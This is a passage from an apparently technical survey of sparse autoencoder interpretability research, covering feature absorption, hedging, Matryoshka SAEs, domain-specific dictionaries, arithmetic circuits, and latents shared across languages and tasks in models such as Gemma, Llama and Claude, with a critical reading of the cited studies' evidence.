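Training can reach this solution in small steps, as Chanin and colleagues proved. Let the parent's encoder row be p − δc and the child's decoder direction c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On a token with both properties, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is

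(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

which is correct for every δ. The average sum of the latents' values is

0.045 × 1 + 0.005 × (2 − δ) = 0.055 − 0.005δ

Every increase in δ lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the reconstruction error at zero, so gradient descent favours full absorption. The proof allows the child's decoder direction to have a length greater than one. If the length is fixed at one, the child's value must rise to √2 at full absorption, and the average sum is about 0.052, which is still less than 0.055.

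The same thing happened when Chanin and colleagues trained four-latent SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate wherever the child was present.

In a more realistic variant, the parent feature's strength varied. Absorption was then partial, because a single child latent can't adjust the strengths of parent and child separately. When both features were at full strength, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. Absorption was also partial when the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time.

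SAEs that keep only the largest entries in the code have no sparsity penalty, but they absorbed features too. If one latent can represent what would otherwise take two, the SAE can use the other entry to reduce reconstruction error elsewhere.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real dictionaries using the first-letter task, because its correct answers are known. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at that word, then compared each probe with the latent whose encoder row was most similar to it. None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries matched the probes' performance.

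One of these dictionaries, at layer 3, has about 16,000 latents, of which 59 fire on an average token. Its latent for words beginning with S, the earlier example of a generic feature, had an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified this word correctly. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The cosine between this latent's decoder direction and the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

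Ablating the "short" latent greatly lowered the model's score for S relative to the other letters. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. These results are strong evidence that the model was using the "starts with S" content, and that the dictionary had stored this content in the latent for one word.

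To measure how common absorption was, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for that letter. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest ablation effect and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

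Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and varied a lot between letters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports more absorption at higher SAE capacity in tests on Qwen-2.5-3B.

The rate probably understates the problem, since it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed content. It also covers only layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because ablating a latent at the original word has little effect once attention has moved the letter information to the position where the model answers. However, spelling especially favours absorption because a given word always has the same first letter, so properties that depend on context may suffer less.

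Absorption distorts the measures of breadth described earlier. A parent latent with many gaps fires less often than the property occurs, and it may seem absent from domains where specialised latents have replaced it. Ablating the parent also understates the property's effect because of these gaps.

### Hedging

A narrower dictionary leaves less room for absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few entries mixes correlated features into the same latent.

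Their simplest example has two perpendicular features, a parent and a child, and an SAE with a single latent. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, and the rest have neither. A latent that points along the parent reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses the child, so its average squared error is 0.05.

Tilting the latent slightly towards the child adds a small error on inputs with the parent alone but removes a larger error on inputs with both. If the SAE has no constants and uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, the best latent has a child component about 0.24 times as large as its parent component, and its average error is about 0.038. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained had a very similar ratio, about a quarter.

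A stronger sparsity penalty does not remove the mixture here, because the child never occurs without the parent and so the mixture does not make the latent fire on more inputs. If the child can occur alone but is more common alongside the parent, a high enough penalty can remove the mixture. If the two features occur together less often than chance would predict, the latent includes a negative amount of the second, and the penalty again makes no difference.

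| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| When it gets worse | As the dictionary gets wider | As the dictionary gets narrower |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other, or nearly does | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Effect on a broad latent | It stays silent in some cases | Its direction includes part of another feature |

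To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens. They made two copies of each SAE, added 64 latents to one, and trained both on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the missing feature's content once a new latent represents that feature. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Absorption should not affect this measure because it changes the parent's encoder row but not its decoder direction.

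The dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, but it occurred at every width. In one case, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. An old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links, lost more of the new latent's direction than any other old latent did.

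Neither a small dictionary nor a large one therefore gives a clean general feature by itself. The small dictionary's broad "rel" latent also contained some CSS, and a large dictionary, which breaks up broad latents, may leave "short" out of its "starts with S" latent.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries of increasing size. The first 128 latents might form the smallest dictionary, the first 512 the next, and so on up to the full width. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and training minimises the sum of their losses.

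This penalises absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. If the first latent doesn't fire on "short", the larger dictionary can still reconstruct the activation, but the smallest one loses the "starts with S" information. The smallest dictionary also has very few latents to cover all text, so they tend to represent common, general properties. Larger dictionaries can then add narrower latents without replacing the broad ones.

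Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with a tree of parent and child features. An ordinary SAE absorbed the parents, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the original directions almost exactly. To see how absorption arises in text, they also trained ordinary SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

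Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an average of 40 active latents per token. The Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than the other designs, and their latents overlapped less. They also did better when researchers used a few latents to detect a concept or tried to erase one concept without damaging others. Their performance on such tasks often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, whereas other designs got worse. However, the Matryoshka SAEs had a slightly higher reconstruction error.

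*SAEBench* (2025) compared seven SAE designs on a range of tests, mainly using dictionaries with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. According to *CE-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark, the Matryoshka design performed best. The comparison was not fully independent, since Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both *SAEBench* and the Matryoshka paper.

The smallest nested dictionaries have very few latents, so they are prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* describes the design as reducing absorption at the expense of more hedging, and proposes giving each nested loss its own weight. For hierarchical features, hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight could make the two effects cancel. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave almost perfect latents.

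The improvement was less consistent when Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, with five nested dictionaries ranging in size from 128 to 32,768. They gave each dictionary's loss a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. With a fraction of about 0.75, the SAE did better than an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several measures, including concept detection and feature splitting. Higher fractions did better on a test of removing spurious correlations, and the researchers could not explain why. No single weight can balance the two errors for every feature, because the right balance depends on how often each parent and child occur together.

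Another limit, which *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, is that the nested losses keep the early latents general but do not guarantee that the same useful latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels. Because the design favours broad latents, finding them in the smallest dictionary is weak evidence that the model itself computes with them, unless ablation or steering supports it.

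### Dark matter

All of these dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained. Olah used the term "dark matter" for features too rare for an SAE to find. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use it for everything the reconstruction misses. They subtracted the reconstruction from the activation to get an error vector, and found that linear functions of the activation could predict about half of this vector and more than 90% of its length.

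Larger SAEs mostly struggled with the same contexts as smaller ones, so the errors probably don't come only from rare features, which a wider dictionary should steadily capture. Engels and colleagues suggest that the part of the error that is not linearly predictable may be different in kind from the rest. A more thorough search for the best sparse code reduced this part only very slightly, while predicting it from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more. Increasing the width alone may therefore never make a dictionary complete.

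### Training on one domain

Researchers can also find narrower latents by changing the training text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text. They used six medical question-and-answer datasets with about 195,000 examples, or 50 million tokens, in total. Most of the examples were multiple-choice exam questions. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million latents.

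On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries did. The language model also performed better when it ran on these SAEs' reconstructions. A linear function predicted less of their remaining error, which suggests they had learned linear features that the general dictionaries missed.

O'Neill and colleagues also scored written explanations of the latents, using a method similar to that of Heap and colleagues. The medical dictionary had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations, and the hair cells of the inner ear. Their Gemma Scope examples were mostly latents for common words, such as "often", "used", and the articles "a" and "an". The explanations had F1 scores above 0.9 for all the listed examples from both dictionaries, so the difference was in subject matter. The medical dictionary still had some generic latents, including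 one for negation. Another fired on "lapse" inside "prolapse", which is more a spelling pattern than a medical concept.

The comparison favours the medical SAEs because they were trained on the kind of text used to test them, and the Gemma Scope SAEs were not. The paper also evaluates the explanations on the same dataset used for training. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. That conclusion is too strong, because the medical SAEs still left an unexplained remainder. The discussion mentions successful steering experiments, but the paper gives no results for them.

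Earlier experiments on Gemma 2B show why better reconstruction doesn't have to come from new latents. The experiments used a general SAE and small collections of textbooks on single subjects, with 1 to 10 million tokens per collection. They compared three methods: fine-tuning the general SAE on the textbooks, training a small new SAE on them, and training a small SAE on the general SAE's errors on them.

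The first two methods were slightly better at restoring the language model's performance. But fine-tuning barely changed the latents, and their top-activating examples supported the same interpretations as before. The latents of the SAE trained on the errors were rarer in web text and less similar to those in the general dictionary. In a blind comparison with the latents of the small new SAE, two raters judged them more specific to the subject. One latent for mathematics fired on the base cases of proofs by induction. These results come from one model, and the ratings were subjective.

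### Hidden or manufactured?

The specialised latents could be features that a dictionary misses when trained on broad data, or combinations that narrow data produces. The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet supports the first explanation. Suppose 1% of web text is medical, and mononucleosis comes up once in 100 million tokens of web text, always in the medical part. It then comes up once in a million tokens of medical text. By the rule, a dictionary trained on web text would need about 100 million working latents to have an even chance of including a feature for it. One trained on medical text would need only about 1 million, so changing the data would have the same effect here as making the dictionary a hundred times larger.

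Refusal is another example. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text had no latents for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data did. Training an SAE doesn't change the model, so the information about refusal must already have been in the model's activations.

But narrow data can also affect how an SAE divides that information among its latents. Two properties that vary separately in general text may nearly always occur together in examination questions, so an SAE can use one latent for both instead of two. The medical dictionary had a latent whose explanation was "femur in orthopedic injuries". Femurs also appear in texts on archaeology and anatomy, but in questions about patients they are often broken. The latent may match a single feature that the model uses, or it may combine separate features for the femur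 and for injury.

Generic features can disappear in the opposite way. If a property is present throughout the medical text, the SAE can include it in the constant it adds to every reconstruction, so no latent has to represent it. A dictionary trained on one domain may then seem more specialised than the model's own processing of that domain.

Testing the femur latent on other text would help distinguish these possibilities. A latent for the bone itself should also fire when an archaeological report mentions a femur, while a merged latent should fire less there and might respond to injuries to other bones. Even if the latent fires only when both features are present, researchers would still have to show that the combination affects the output in a way that the separate features do not.

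## Do simple problems draw on the same few features?

A latent that fires in many domains may only track something superficial that they share, such as line breaks. A model using the same latent to solve problems that look different is better evidence of a generic feature. Researchers have looked for such reuse in arithmetic, tasks posed in several languages, and short puzzles whose answers depend on the prompt. They found some in each case, but the strength of this evidence depends on how they selected the parts of the model they compared and whether they tested what those parts do.

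### Addition outside arithmetic

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a transcoder with 30 million latents across all the model's layers, and traced how the latents active on a prompt affected one another and the answer. The model computed 36 + 59 along two parallel paths, one that roughly estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. The second path relied on a latent that works like one entry in a memorised addition table. It fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

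This latent also fired on many texts that contain no written sum. In a list of references, it fired on an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so the year is the volume number plus 1959:

1959 + 36 = 1995

In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature fired just before the number giving the minute when a measurement ended. The measurement had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the expected number was 45. The feature also fired in a table of costs that rose by a similar amount in every row.

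Lindsey and colleagues then tested whether the model used the latent to predict the year. When they replaced the latent with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the original latent also changed the prediction, mainly through its effect on later latents for the sum.

By the measures described earlier, this latent is narrow because it covers just one of the 55 possible pairs of last digits, but broad because it fires on several unrelated kinds of text. Its role also depends on context. In the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the latents for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9. But because the context showed that a multiplication was still to come, they also activated latents that used 9 as an intermediate result, and the model correctly answered 27.

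These examples were selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They don't know how the model recognises that a volume number is something to add.

### August plus six months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Engels, Michaud and colleagues had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space, and small transformers trained only on modular addition also compute with circles. There was therefore good reason to expect a method specific to months, in which the model starts at August and rotates by six months to reach February.

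Llama does something else:

August → 8

8 + 6 = 14

14 → February

The model does ordinary addition and converts the sum to a month only afterwards. The addition still involves circles, but they represent numbers. For a period T, a number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by a multiple of T sit at the same point. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. This fits the earlier paper *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix and add them by manipulating the helix.

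Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the interpretability company where several of the study's authors work, explains that the model solves a small addition problem on each circle. These are the remainders for August plus six:

| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The period of 10 gives the last digit, and the period of 20 narrows the sum to 14, 34, 54 and so on. The longer periods rule out the larger candidates. In theory, the circle with period 100 could identify the sum by itself, but 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 180 degrees on the circle with period 2.

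#### Moving the sum between tasks

Feucht and colleagues tested this account with activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one prompt into the model's processing of another. They first searched the residual stream at the last token for small subspaces that held the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the answer worked almost perfectly. Ordinary addition showed a similar pattern, so this block seems to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

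They then copied the result of one task into another. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February. Transfers from addition succeeded at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks, and for months they succeeded about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. In the other direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14. These transfers gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never made the model output a month.

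This second experiment is the strongest evidence against rotation around a circle of months. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so a circle with period 12 puts them at the same point. But when Feucht and colleagues copied them into addition prompts, the model output different numbers, so the two sums were still distinct at layer 18. The model also often computed the right sum for months questions it answered wrongly, with the correct sum appearing in 63% of those transfers. For "twenty months after October", for example, it could reach 30 and then fail to convert it to June.

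The outputs that were too large by 100 also fit the account. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with dates and times.

Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months throughout Llama's layers at the token that names the starting month. But at the last token, where the model forms its answer, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition at layer 18. So Llama does represent months in a circle, as earlier work found, but that finding was a poor guide to how Llama calculates with them.

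#### The shared neurons

Much of the addition depends on a few neurons. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output lies largely in the subspace that holds the answer. They found 28 for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for hours, months and weekdays were among the 28 for addition, except one for hours. The layer has about 14,000 neurons, so random sets of 16 and 28 would share about 0.03 neurons on average.

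Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP block to zero only reduced it to 86%. The 28 fall into groups that each handle a single period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing these two shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

This is strong evidence of reuse, because the tasks share neurons and each can use a result computed in another. But all four tasks are addition with different names for the numbers, so the finding does not suggest that addition shares parts with, say, spelling. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they did not test subtraction, such as four months before July, or work out how 14 becomes February. To control the answer through the circles alone, they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so later layers probably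 use other information too. Goodfire suggests that models reuse parts because they have a limited number of parameters. This is plausible, but these experiments do not test it.

Claude and Llama also seem to use different units for addition. Claude's transcoder has a latent for "6 plus 9", whereas Llama has a group of neurons that handle every sum modulo 10. Both can supply the last digit. The difference could come from the models or from the tools, since nobody applied both methods to the same model here.

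### The same latents in different languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, latents for smallness and for opposites activated latents for largeness. Other latents tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word. Of the 27 latents in groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified graph for every prompt, so the three computations were similar but not identical.

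In another test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latents for opposites and activated synonym latents taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. This supports the idea that the operation does not depend on the language. However, they had to activate the synonym latents at six times their strength in the English prompt.

#### How much do languages share?

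To measure sharing more generally, Lindsey and colleagues used paragraphs on many topics with translations into French and Chinese. For each paragraph and pair of languages, they recorded which latents fired anywhere in each version. They divided the number that fired in both versions by the number that fired in at least one, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). For example, if 300 latents fire in each version and 200 of them fire in both, then 400 fire in at least one, so the IoU is 200/400 = 0.5.

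The baseline was the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some latents fire in almost any paragraph. Latents in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared more. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different writing system.

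The comparison suggests that sharing grows with model size, but it involves only two models. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Bogdanov and Huang found that size was a poor guide among five smaller models. These had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and solved the same school mathematics problems in six languages. The SAEs let 128 latents fire on each token, and the shared fraction is the proportion of these that fire in both languages:

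| Model | Parameters | Shared fraction, depending on layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 1.7 and 4 billion | From 11–15% up to 50–62% with depth |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 4–6% |

The two Qwen models had similar results despite their different sizes, while Gemma's and Llama's results differed widely. A wider range of sizes might still show a trend with size. The study used only problems that a model had solved in all six languages, so its results may not apply when a model does well in one language and badly in another.

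Even the lowest and highest fractions are hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random sets of 128 latents from a Llama dictionary of 12,288 would share 128 × 128/12,288 ≈ 1.3 latents, or about 1%, so 4–6% is low but above this simple estimate. Gemma's fraction of around 90% means about 115 of the 128 latents were the same. That could reflect shared reasoning, but it would also happen if about 115 latents fired on almost every token of any mathematics problem. Comparing different problems, as Lindsey and colleagues did with paragraphs, would help separate the two explanations.

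To test what the shared latents do, Bogdanov and Huang replaced the latents' values in one language with their values in another and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In 86% of the comparisons, values from the same problem changed these probabilities less than values from a different problem did. The shared latents therefore seem to carry some information about the problem itself.

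They also trained SAEs with an extra objective that rewarded similar codes for the same problem in every language. This made the codes more similar at nearly every layer, but it did not reliably make the shared latents easier to interchange. Swapping them caused less disruption per shared latent at all 25 Qwen layers but only 7 of the 17 Llama layers, and more at all 16 Gemma layers. An SAE can therefore produce more similar codes for two languages without finding latents that serve the same function in both.

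#### Most recurring latents do little for translation

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that make a model start translating. They used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, with four combinations of source, target and prompt language. They kept a latent only if it fired strongly in most examples and removing it changed the model's state in a consistent direction.

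In Gemma 2, between 42 and 83 latents passed in each combination, and 22 passed in all four. The model's 26 layers have about 16,000 latents each, so four random sets of this size would almost never share even one. But recurrence alone is not enough to show a shared translation mechanism.

Nguyen and colleagues then doubled or removed each of the 22 latents and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. A latent that starts translation should improve the score when doubled and lower it when removed. Only one latent, at layer 10, clearly had both effects. In all 23 combinations of six languages they tested, some without English, doubling this latent raised the score by 1.0 to 7.5 points and removing it lowered the score. The effects of the other 21 latents were mostly small or inconsistent.

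Gemma 3 happened to have 22 recurring latents as well, and one of them, at layer 20, again stood out, though less sharply. Six others also changed the score in the expected directions in all four original combinations, but their effects were generally smaller. Removing another latent, at layer 12, lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also lowered the score, so it didn't behave like a switch for translation. A latent can therefore recur because translation requires it, because it helps with something more basic, or because it responds to some aspect of the prompts that has little effect on the answer.

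#### Shared signals that a dictionary can miss

Counting shared latents can also miss something the model shares. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to study when a model determines the language and content of its answer. They took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's activation from the successful prompt into the failing one.

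At layers 15 and 16, patching in an activation from a prompt for translation into English made the model answer in English. An activation from a different sentence worked equally well, and so did an average over many sentences. Starting at layer 17, only an activation from the matching sentence improved the content. The model chose between closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, at around layer 24, and patching had only a weak effect on that choice. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen model and a Llama model. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that later layers encode the language.

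The English signal is generic, because one direction has the same effect whatever the sentence. But Qian and Scherrer could not reproduce its effect with SAE latents. Copying whole activations or their averages made 76% to 97% of outputs English, compared with 0% to 5% when adding and removing selected latents. Using up to 100 latents or making the intervention four times as strong did not help.

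Poor reconstruction probably doesn't explain this result in Gemma, where the error was only 4% to 10% of the activation's length. Poor reconstruction is a more serious problem for the other two models, whose SAEs reconstructed the last token much less accurately. A different dictionary or way of selecting latents might still work, but the result shows that a generic direction can have a large effect without corresponding to a few latents in the dictionary.

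### Copying, labelling, rules and translation

Adding dates and adding numbers are closely related problems. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compared four tasks that are less obviously alike. They used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents at layer 12. The tasks were:

- **Copying.** The prompt contains a run of random words followed by a target word. The run appears again later, and the model must repeat the target.
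- **Labelling.** The prompt assigns labels to sets of words. For example, "produce" and "smell" together might have the label "find". The model must notice these words among unrelated ones and give the label.
- **Rule completion.** The prompt states rules with invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model must complete one of them for a new case.
- **Translation.** The prompt gives several English words with their German translations, for instance, and the model must translate another.

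Each task had 50,000 examples that the model answered correctly, based on 1,000 different sets of demonstrations or rules. Hoang and colleagues selected latents that were active at the last token of at least 90% of the examples. The latents also had to be active on at least 90% of the questions in at least 90% of the sets, which excluded latents tied to particular words.

For comparison, they selected latents for a factual task, naming the country a city is in, using a different method that searched for the smallest group of latents that could transfer one city's country to another. For example, copying these latents from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model output Japan as Paris's country, without changing other facts about Paris.

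The number of latents selected depended on the task and the type of SAE. The ReLU SAEs use a sparsity penalty, while the TopK SAEs keep only the largest entries in the code:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Labelling | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| Rule completion | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Translation | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| City and country | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

Most of the latents selected for the first four tasks were specific to one task, but some recurred. In the TopK dictionary, copying and labelling had an IoU of 0.40, which, given the sizes of the two sets, means that four of the five copying latents were also labelling latents. In the Matryoshka dictionary, labelling had an IoU of 0.36 with translation and 0.31 with rule completion, sharing eight latents with each. The highest IoU in the ReLU dictionary was only 0.13, between labelling and rule completion,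 which shared about 12 latents.

#### Could the overlap be chance?

If each set were a random sample, the expected number of shared latents would be the product of the set sizes divided by the size of the dictionary. For sets of 5 and 25, this is

5 × 25/65,536 ≈ 0.002

If the TopK sets of 5 and 9 latents were drawn at random from the whole dictionary, they would share about 0.0007 latents on average. They actually share four, so random drawing clearly doesn't explain the overlap.

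But this baseline is too easy to beat. The selection keeps only latents that fire almost every time at the last token, and few latents in a sparse dictionary do. A dense latent that fires on nearly all text would pass for every task, even if it had nothing to do with any of them. A fairer baseline would draw only from latents that fire often enough to pass.

The size of that smaller pool is unknown, but in the TopK dictionary it must be at least 22, because rule completion alone has 22 latents. With a pool of 22, sets of 5 and 9 would share about two latents on average, and four or more about 7% of the time. The real pool is probably larger, but this extreme case shows that the expected overlap could be thousands of times higher than the simple estimate.

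The format of the prompts could also produce overlap. Copying and labelling both use lists of unrelated words, so a latent for text without grammar could fire throughout both. This explanation is less convincing for the overlaps between labelling and the other two tasks, whose prompts look quite different. But all four tasks repeat a pattern and stop where an answer is due, and a latent could respond to that layout without helping to find the answer. Researchers could test this with prompts that have the same layout but nothing to copy or look up. If the shared latents still fired, they would probably be responding to the format.

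#### What happens when the latents are removed

Hoang and colleagues removed each set of latents at the last token and measured accuracy on questions that the model had previously answered correctly. As a control, they removed other latents that fired about as often and as strongly, in sets of the same size. The table gives the accuracy after removing the selected latents, with the average for the controls in brackets:

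| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labelling | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rule completion | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing the selected latents did more damage than the controls in all 12 cases, and the difference was sometimes very large. For example, removing nine TopK latents reduced accuracy on labelling from 100% to 18.4%. The controls make it unlikely that removing just any set of frequently active latents would have done the same.

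This is good evidence that the sets contribute to the tasks, but it doesn't show whether the damage comes mostly from the shared latents or mostly from the specific ones. Removing only the four latents that copying and labelling share, and testing both tasks, would address this. The ablations also don't completely rule out the format explanation, because the model may need to recognise a repeated pattern before it can continue it.

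#### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues call the latents from the factual task value-like and those from the other tasks pointer-like, although they regard translation as a mixture of the two. A value-like latent is tied to a fixed piece of information, such as the country France. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt provides, such as repeating the word that followed the current one earlier in the prompt. The terms come from programming, where a pointer refers to the place where a value is stored.

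None of the latents selected for the four prompt-based tasks was in the factual set of the same dictionary. At first sight, this suggests that the model keeps facts and operations apart. But in the ReLU dictionary, the factual set has 12,900 latents, almost a fifth of the total. A random set of 78 latents, the number selected for rule completion, would share about 15 with it:

78 × 12,900/65,536 ≈ 15

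An overlap of zero is therefore far below chance and needs an explanation too. The different selection methods are an obvious candidate. The method for the prompt-based tasks favours latents that are active in nearly every example. The factual method selects the smallest set of latents that can turn one city's country into another's, so including a latent with the same value for both cities would not help. Hoang and colleagues claim this division only for the selected sets, not for the whole dictionary. Applying the same selection method to all five tasks would be a better test.

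#### Why a shared latent can have scattered effects

Hoang and colleagues also removed latents one at a time, each in up to 64 contexts. They recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed in each context, then tested whether the changes pointed in a consistent direction.

A simplified example shows why a latent that always does the same job can fail this test. Suppose that removing a copying latent lowers the score of the correct word by 1 and changes nothing else. If the possible answers are "apple" and "car", the changes in their scores are

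(−1, 0) when the answer is "apple"

(0, −1) when the answer is "car"

These two changes are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. A latent for France that always lowered the score of "France" would change the scores in the same direction each time, giving a cosine of 1. If a copying task has K equally common answers, the average cosine between the changes in two randomly chosen contexts is 1/K. With 100 answers, the average is 0.01, even though the latent helps with copying every time.

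Removing a latent always changes the residual stream along the same decoder direction, but later layers can turn that change into different outputs. For example, an attention head might use the direction to select which earlier word to attend to, then copy information from that word. Similarly, when Claude gave the opposite of "small", Lindsey and colleagues found that the latents for opposites seemed to work partly by changing where attention heads attended.

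This complicates the earlier suggestion that an operation's regularity lies in its effect. A list of the tokens that a pointer-like latent promotes may look random. A better test is whether removing the latent lowers the score of the correct answer in each context, whatever that answer is.

The results for the prompt-based tasks are consistent with this explanation. They cover 239 latents, counting each latent once for every task that selected it. Only three had effects along a single direction, and another three within a small subspace. The effects of 74 were diffuse or high-dimensional, and the remaining 159 did not fit any of the study's categories. The study's conclusion about diffuse effects is therefore based on about a third of the latents. The correct answer also changed from prompt to prompt, so some scatter was to be expected.

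Value-like latents had more orderly effects. Among the 10,632 with enough data, the effects had low-dimensional structure in 14% of cases for ReLU, 36% for TopK and 30% for Matryoshka, but only 25 latents had effects along a single direction. For example, removing a latent for France might raise the score of another country in one sentence and of a language in another. All of these measurements come from one layer of a small model, and from prompts that Hoang and colleagues designed to separate facts from operations, whereas ordinary text often requires both at once.

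## Does shared machinery show that a model is modular?

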